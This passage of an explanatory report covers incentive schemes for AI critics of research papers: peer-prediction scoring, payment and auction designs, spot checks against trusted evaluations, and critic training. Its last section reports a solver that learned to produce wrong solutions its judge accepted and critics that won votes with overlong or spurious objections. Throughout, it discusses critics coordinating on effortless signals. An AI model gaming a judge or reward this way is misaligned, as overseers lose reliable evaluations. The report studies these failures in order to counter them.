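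Giving the predictor the abstract removes credit only for what it can infer from the abstract. If critics have learned to condemn papers with long abstracts, and the predictor has no information about this, A's verdict still helps to predict B's and earns a reward.

Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is an approximate equilibrium if the predictor is accurate enough. The predictor's average error, in the same logarithmic units as the score, limits what a reviewer can gain by being careless or dishonest. The proof guarantees effort only if this error is smaller than what careful reading adds to the score. That is hard to achieve with long texts because the errors on each word add up. An error of 0.05 a word over 300 words comes to 15 units, while the largest gap they measured between human and AI reviews was 10. The support for their method therefore comes from their experiments.

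They estimate the probabilities in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 rewrites each review in a standard format to remove differences of style and summaries of the paper. Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, then gives the probability of each word. In the second, GPT-4 splits B's review into single judgments and rates how far A's review supports each one, from −3 (strong contradiction) to 3 (strong support). A's score is the sum of these ratings.

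The sum leaves out everything that B did not mention, because nobody can list the objections B might have made. A correct objection that only A raised adds nothing to A's score. A false one lowers the score only if it contradicts B, so a reviewer might raise her score by listing every flaw she can imagine. Lu and colleagues tested deletions and replacements but left more sophisticated manipulation to future work.

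#### Human reviews against machine reviews

Lu and colleagues ran their tests on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference, and 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They took two reviews of the same paper or restaurant, altered one and scored it again. The average score fell when they deleted half the review's sentences or half its judgments, and when they replaced it with a review of something else. The replacement showed up much less clearly in scores based only on the reviewers' numerical ratings.

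They then replaced one of the two human reviews of a paper with a review written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The table shows how far the average score fell over 500 comparisons. The last column estimates how often the human review scored higher, assuming the differences follow a bell curve, which they roughly do.

| Predictor sees | Replacement written by | Average fall in score | Standard deviation | Human review scores higher |
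|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Review only** | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% |
| **Review only** | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
| **Review and abstract** | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |
| **Review and abstract** | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |

Showing the predictor the abstract makes the score much better at separating human reviews from GPT-4's. An editor would need about 30 papers to separate the two by two standard errors if the predictor sees the abstract, and about 200 if it doesn't. The score can therefore rank reviewers over many papers, but it is not very informative about a single review.

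Lu and colleagues assumed that human reviews were better than GPT-4's, and the predictor always had to guess a human peer's review. The score may therefore reward reviews for resembling what people write. This weakness matters more now than it did in 2024, because one AI system in the PRISM benchmark caught more critical flaws than human reviewers did, and a score that favours human-like reviews could penalise the better critic. If the peers were AI critics too, the score might instead reward whatever language models tend to write about papers.

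#### Later scores for text

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) developed the method into a score called GEM and used it to compare reviews by different language models. It checked GEM against human ratings of review quality and tested it on reviews that the researchers had degraded or manipulated.

Scores of this kind are still unreliable for single items. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), scores based on mutual information ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair with one problematic response 64% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

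When a trusted review is available, other reviews can be scored against it. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) does this for students' peer reviews, using an instructor's review as the reference. It cites a finding by Wu and Hartline that a language model asked to do this scoring directly may give fabricated comments a higher expected score. The paper instead uses a language model to turn each review into answers on a set of rubric points, then applies a numerical proper scoring rule to those answers.

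GEM comes closest of these to testing peer prediction on AI critics of research, but human ratings of a review's quality do not show whether its objections are right. There may be no published experiment that trains critics of research on a peer-prediction score, or that checks whether critics with higher scores find more real flaws. The planted-error benchmarks would make the second experiment easy to run.

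### Paying academic reviewers

*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) describes a payment scheme for a whole conference. Authors bid for review slots in a currency they can earn only by reviewing. If there are 500 slots, the 500 highest bids win, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. The proceeds go to the reviewers. The auction is meant to discourage weak submissions, since authors now lose almost nothing by submitting weak papers, so it may suit an editor who receives many machine-written papers.

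Reviewers score each paper on a fixed list of criteria, ordered from least to most effort, such as clarity, correctness and overall quality. Each paper has at least three reviewers, A, B and C. After they submit their scores, A forecasts B's score on the first criterion, sees C's score on it, and forecasts B's again. A repeats this for each later criterion, and B and C play the same game in turn.

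A receives the logarithmic score of both forecasts, plus the amount by which C's forecast of A's score improves once C has seen B's score. Srinivasan and Morgenstern prove that honest scores and forecasts are a strict equilibrium, and that with suitable weights on the two kinds of payment, this equilibrium pays more than any in which nobody reads.

The order of the criteria removes the reward for signals that take little effort, an idea that Kong and Schoenebeck proposed in 2018. Suppose every reviewer copies her clarity score into the box for correctness. Before C forecasts A's correctness score, she sees B's clarity score and judges the paper's clarity herself. B's correctness score then adds nothing to the forecast, so A earns nothing for hers. This works only for features on the editor's list of criteria, so if reviewers coordinate on the length of the abstract, the list must include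 length.

The weights also have to be extreme when reviewers are unreliable. In the running example, with "flawed" or "sound" as the only criterion, an honest critic earns 0.017 on average for its verdict but loses 0.93 for its two forecasts, because nobody can forecast an unreliable peer well. Critics that always say "sound" forecast one another perfectly and score zero on both parts. Honesty therefore pays more only if the verdict's weight is at least 55 times the forecasts' weight, which makes the payments very noisy.

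The scheme is theoretical, and it evaluates reviewers' numerical scores, not written objections. The proofs assume that all reviewers share a prior, that every combination of scores is possible, and that no reviewer cares about the outcome. Srinivasan and Morgenstern suggest showing reviewers statistics on their colleagues' past reviews to make the shared prior more realistic. They also suggest matching papers to reviewers without conflicts of interest.

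The assumption that reviewers have no interest in the outcome is becoming harder to defend. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), which models reviewers who recruit strangers to exchange favourable reviews, observes that work on eliciting honest reviews has concentrated on reviewers without such an interest. Colluders have to write a favourable review that the other reviewers will believe, which used to be the only step that took much effort, and language models have made it easy.

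### A design for AI critics

An editor could combine parts of these schemes. Suppose four critics critique the same paper without seeing one another's work. A separate model splits the critiques into single objections, merges duplicates and removes the writers' names. Each critic then marks the objections it did not write as "real" or "not real". The editor pays for these verdicts using Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, treating each objection as a separate question.

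Suppose half the objections on the list are real, and a critic calls a real one "real" 80% of the time and a false one "real" 30% of the time. Two honest critics then agree on the same objection 63% of the time, and their verdicts on two different objections match 50.5% of the time, so each earns an average of 12.5 cents an objection. After about 125 objections, perhaps a dozen papers' worth, an honest critic's average would be two standard errors above zero. In the running example, reaching that point took twice as many verdicts on whole claims.

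The main advantage of a shared list is that peers can confirm an unusual objection they would not have raised themselves. For example, only one critic in ten might find a flaw alone, while eight in ten would accept it once someone pointed it out. A peer would then confirm the objection 10% of the time if the editor compared critiques directly, and 80% of the time with a shared list.

Paying for verdicts gives critics no reason to look for flaws, so the editor has to pay the writers of objections as well. She could pay a writer a dollar for each peer that calls its objection "real" and charge it 55 cents per peer, since 55% of verdicts are usually "real". A real objection then earns 25 cents per peer on average, and a false one loses 25 cents. A writer expects to profit only if it thinks the objection is more likely real than not. The editor should calculate the charge from verdicts on other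 critics' objections, because a writer could otherwise lower it by submitting many bad ones.

The theorems about honest verdicts don't apply to the writers of objections. A writer does best by persuading its peers, which is easier with a true objection but also possible with a false one.

#### Where a lone correct critic loses

Some real flaws remain hard to see even after somebody has described them. Suppose peers accept a particular correct objection only 20% of the time. Its writer loses 35 cents per peer. A second critic that also sees the flaw expects to lose 35 cents if it says "real", because it matches a peer 20% of the time on this objection and 55% of the time on a different one. If it says "not real", it expects to gain 35 cents.

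Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a critic knows nothing about an objection beyond its own verdict. A critic that doesn't realise it is alone still has a reason to be honest, because after judging an objection real, it expects a peer to judge that objection real 66% of the time and a different one real 55% of the time. But a model in training can learn which kinds of objection its peers reject. If they usually dismiss complaints about missing analyses, it will stop making them, even though the planted errors that every system in Litvak's comparison missed were omissions.

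Asking critics to forecast one another's verdicts might help. If the few who see the flaw expect most others to miss it, "real" can be the surprisingly popular verdict even when only 20% choose it. This requires more than four critics, and their errors must be independent.

#### Where the known failures enter

| Step | What can go wrong | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Writing critiques** | All the critics miss the same flaw, so it never reaches the list | Use critics from different developers, and plant errors to measure what they miss |
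| **Splitting them** | The model merges two different objections, or drops the detail that made one correct | Let the writer confirm the shortened version |
| **Judging objections** | Critics give one verdict throughout, or follow a feature of the wording, such as whether the objection cites an equation | Vary the wording, and check some verdicts |
| **Judging objections** | A critic wants the paper accepted, perhaps because its developer wrote it | Exclude that critic |
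| **Subtracting chance agreement** | Critics call every objection about notation "not real" and every one about proofs "real", without reading them | Compare objections of the same type |
| **Paying** | Copies of one model earn 49.5 cents an objection instead of 12.5 | Never compare a critic with its copy |

Critics also lose some of their independence when they read the same objection. A well-written false objection can mislead them all, and the payments then reward them for agreeing.

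### Checking a few claims instead

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, raised the objection about low-effort signals that Shnayder and colleagues cite, and proved that it applies to every rule that works without knowledge of the prior and for any group of three or more. Such a rule can elicit more than one kind of signal. If the editor wants a signal that takes work to obtain, and critics can also see one that takes no effort and pays at least as well, they all do better by reporting the effortless one. Changing the payments can't prevent this, because the editor can't tell from the reports alone which signal they describe.

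Under a much simpler proposal, the editor obtains a trusted evaluation of the claim with some probability and pays the critic according to how well the critic's report agrees with it. Otherwise, she pays a fixed amount. No critic's pay depends on another critic's report, so critics gain nothing by coordinating their reports.

In the running example, she can score each checked verdict by its agreement with the specialist, minus the agreement expected by chance. Honest critics average 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16, and critics that report the length of the abstract average zero. If she pays $37.50 times the score, an honest critic earns $6 on average per check. Reading costs 30 cents, so it is worthwhile if she checks more than 5% of claims, whatever the other critics do.

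She could also pay for agreement between peers on the unchecked claims, using Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with the same multiplier. Honest critics would then earn $3 on an unchecked claim, but critics that coordinate on a feature found in half of papers would earn $18.75. She would have to check 74% of claims for honest reading to pay as well as coordinating. If she cut the peer multiplier to $1, she would still have to check 11%. Peer payments of any size keep the required share above 5%.

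Gao and colleagues prove this for all the rules of this kind they knew of, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's and Robust BTS, given a suitable scoring rule. Their proof requires an effortless signal that divides the claims evenly, but critics can construct one from any text, for example by checking whether the title has an even number of letters. The result doesn't cover the 2005 method, which needs the prior, or the original Bayesian truth serum, which needs a very large population. It also assumes that payments cost nothing, which is realistic for student grades and model rewards but not for money.

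#### What the comparison leaves open

Gao and colleagues hold the two schemes to a strict standard, asking how much checking each needs before no equilibrium pays critics more than honesty. If critics start out honest and never find a shared feature, peer payments alone give them a reason to read, and the editor needs no checks. So whether to add peer payments depends on how likely critics are to find such a feature.

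For example, suppose the editor checks 5% of claims as above and pays for peer agreement on the rest with a multiplier of $7.50. Reporting the length of the abstract becomes more profitable than reading when about one in seven peers does it. If she never checks, one in fourteen is enough. If she checks slightly more than 5% and makes no peer payments, reporting the length is not profitable, however many peers do it.

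A hierarchy can extend the effect of a few checks to many critics. In 2015, de Alfaro and co-authors proposed paying a top layer of graders according to trusted evaluations and each layer below according to a peer-prediction rule. If ten critics at the top each served as the reference for ten others, and each of those for ten more, the editor could give 1,110 critics a reason to be honest by checking only the top ten. According to Gao and colleagues, honesty is then the only equilibrium, provided that the checks on the top layer are strong enough and every grader knows which layer she is in. The second condition is easy to meet with AI critics. However, critics in the lower layers learn to match those above them, including their mistakes.

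Gao and colleagues also propose letting the chance of a check depend on the reports, so that the editor checks more often when their patterns suggest that nobody is reading. Srinivasan and Morgenstern, and Lu and colleagues, cite the 2016 result but try to remove the low-effort signal from the payment instead of checking claims.

### How researchers train critics on other rewards

An outside check works well when one is available. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a short biography, and a critic names the fact most likely to be wrong. A program then checks that one fact against Wikipedia. The critic earns 1 if the fact is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the writer earns the opposite. After training, 88.9% of the facts in the biographies were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact. The critic reduced the number of checks from about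 439,000 to 77,000.

The same saving could apply to research claims. When a critic names the faulty step, the specialist can usually judge that step faster than the whole proof, so spot checks of objections should take less time than spot checks of verdicts. These checks can expose false objections but not missed flaws, so the editor would also need papers with planted errors to test whether critics find them.

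Critics can also learn from a judge's opinion, without an answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, with no further training, voted eight times on whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

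Without a critic, the solver learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early runs its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw properly. They think judge-hacking is probably the normal result unless researchers restrict the players. Wells and co-authors ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critic won votes with spurious objections.

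In the design for AI critics, a writer's peers have the same role as this judge, so the editor should expect the same long, confident objections and would probably need a word limit too. There is also a risk that peers in training, unlike a fixed judge, can learn to accept whatever the other critics write.
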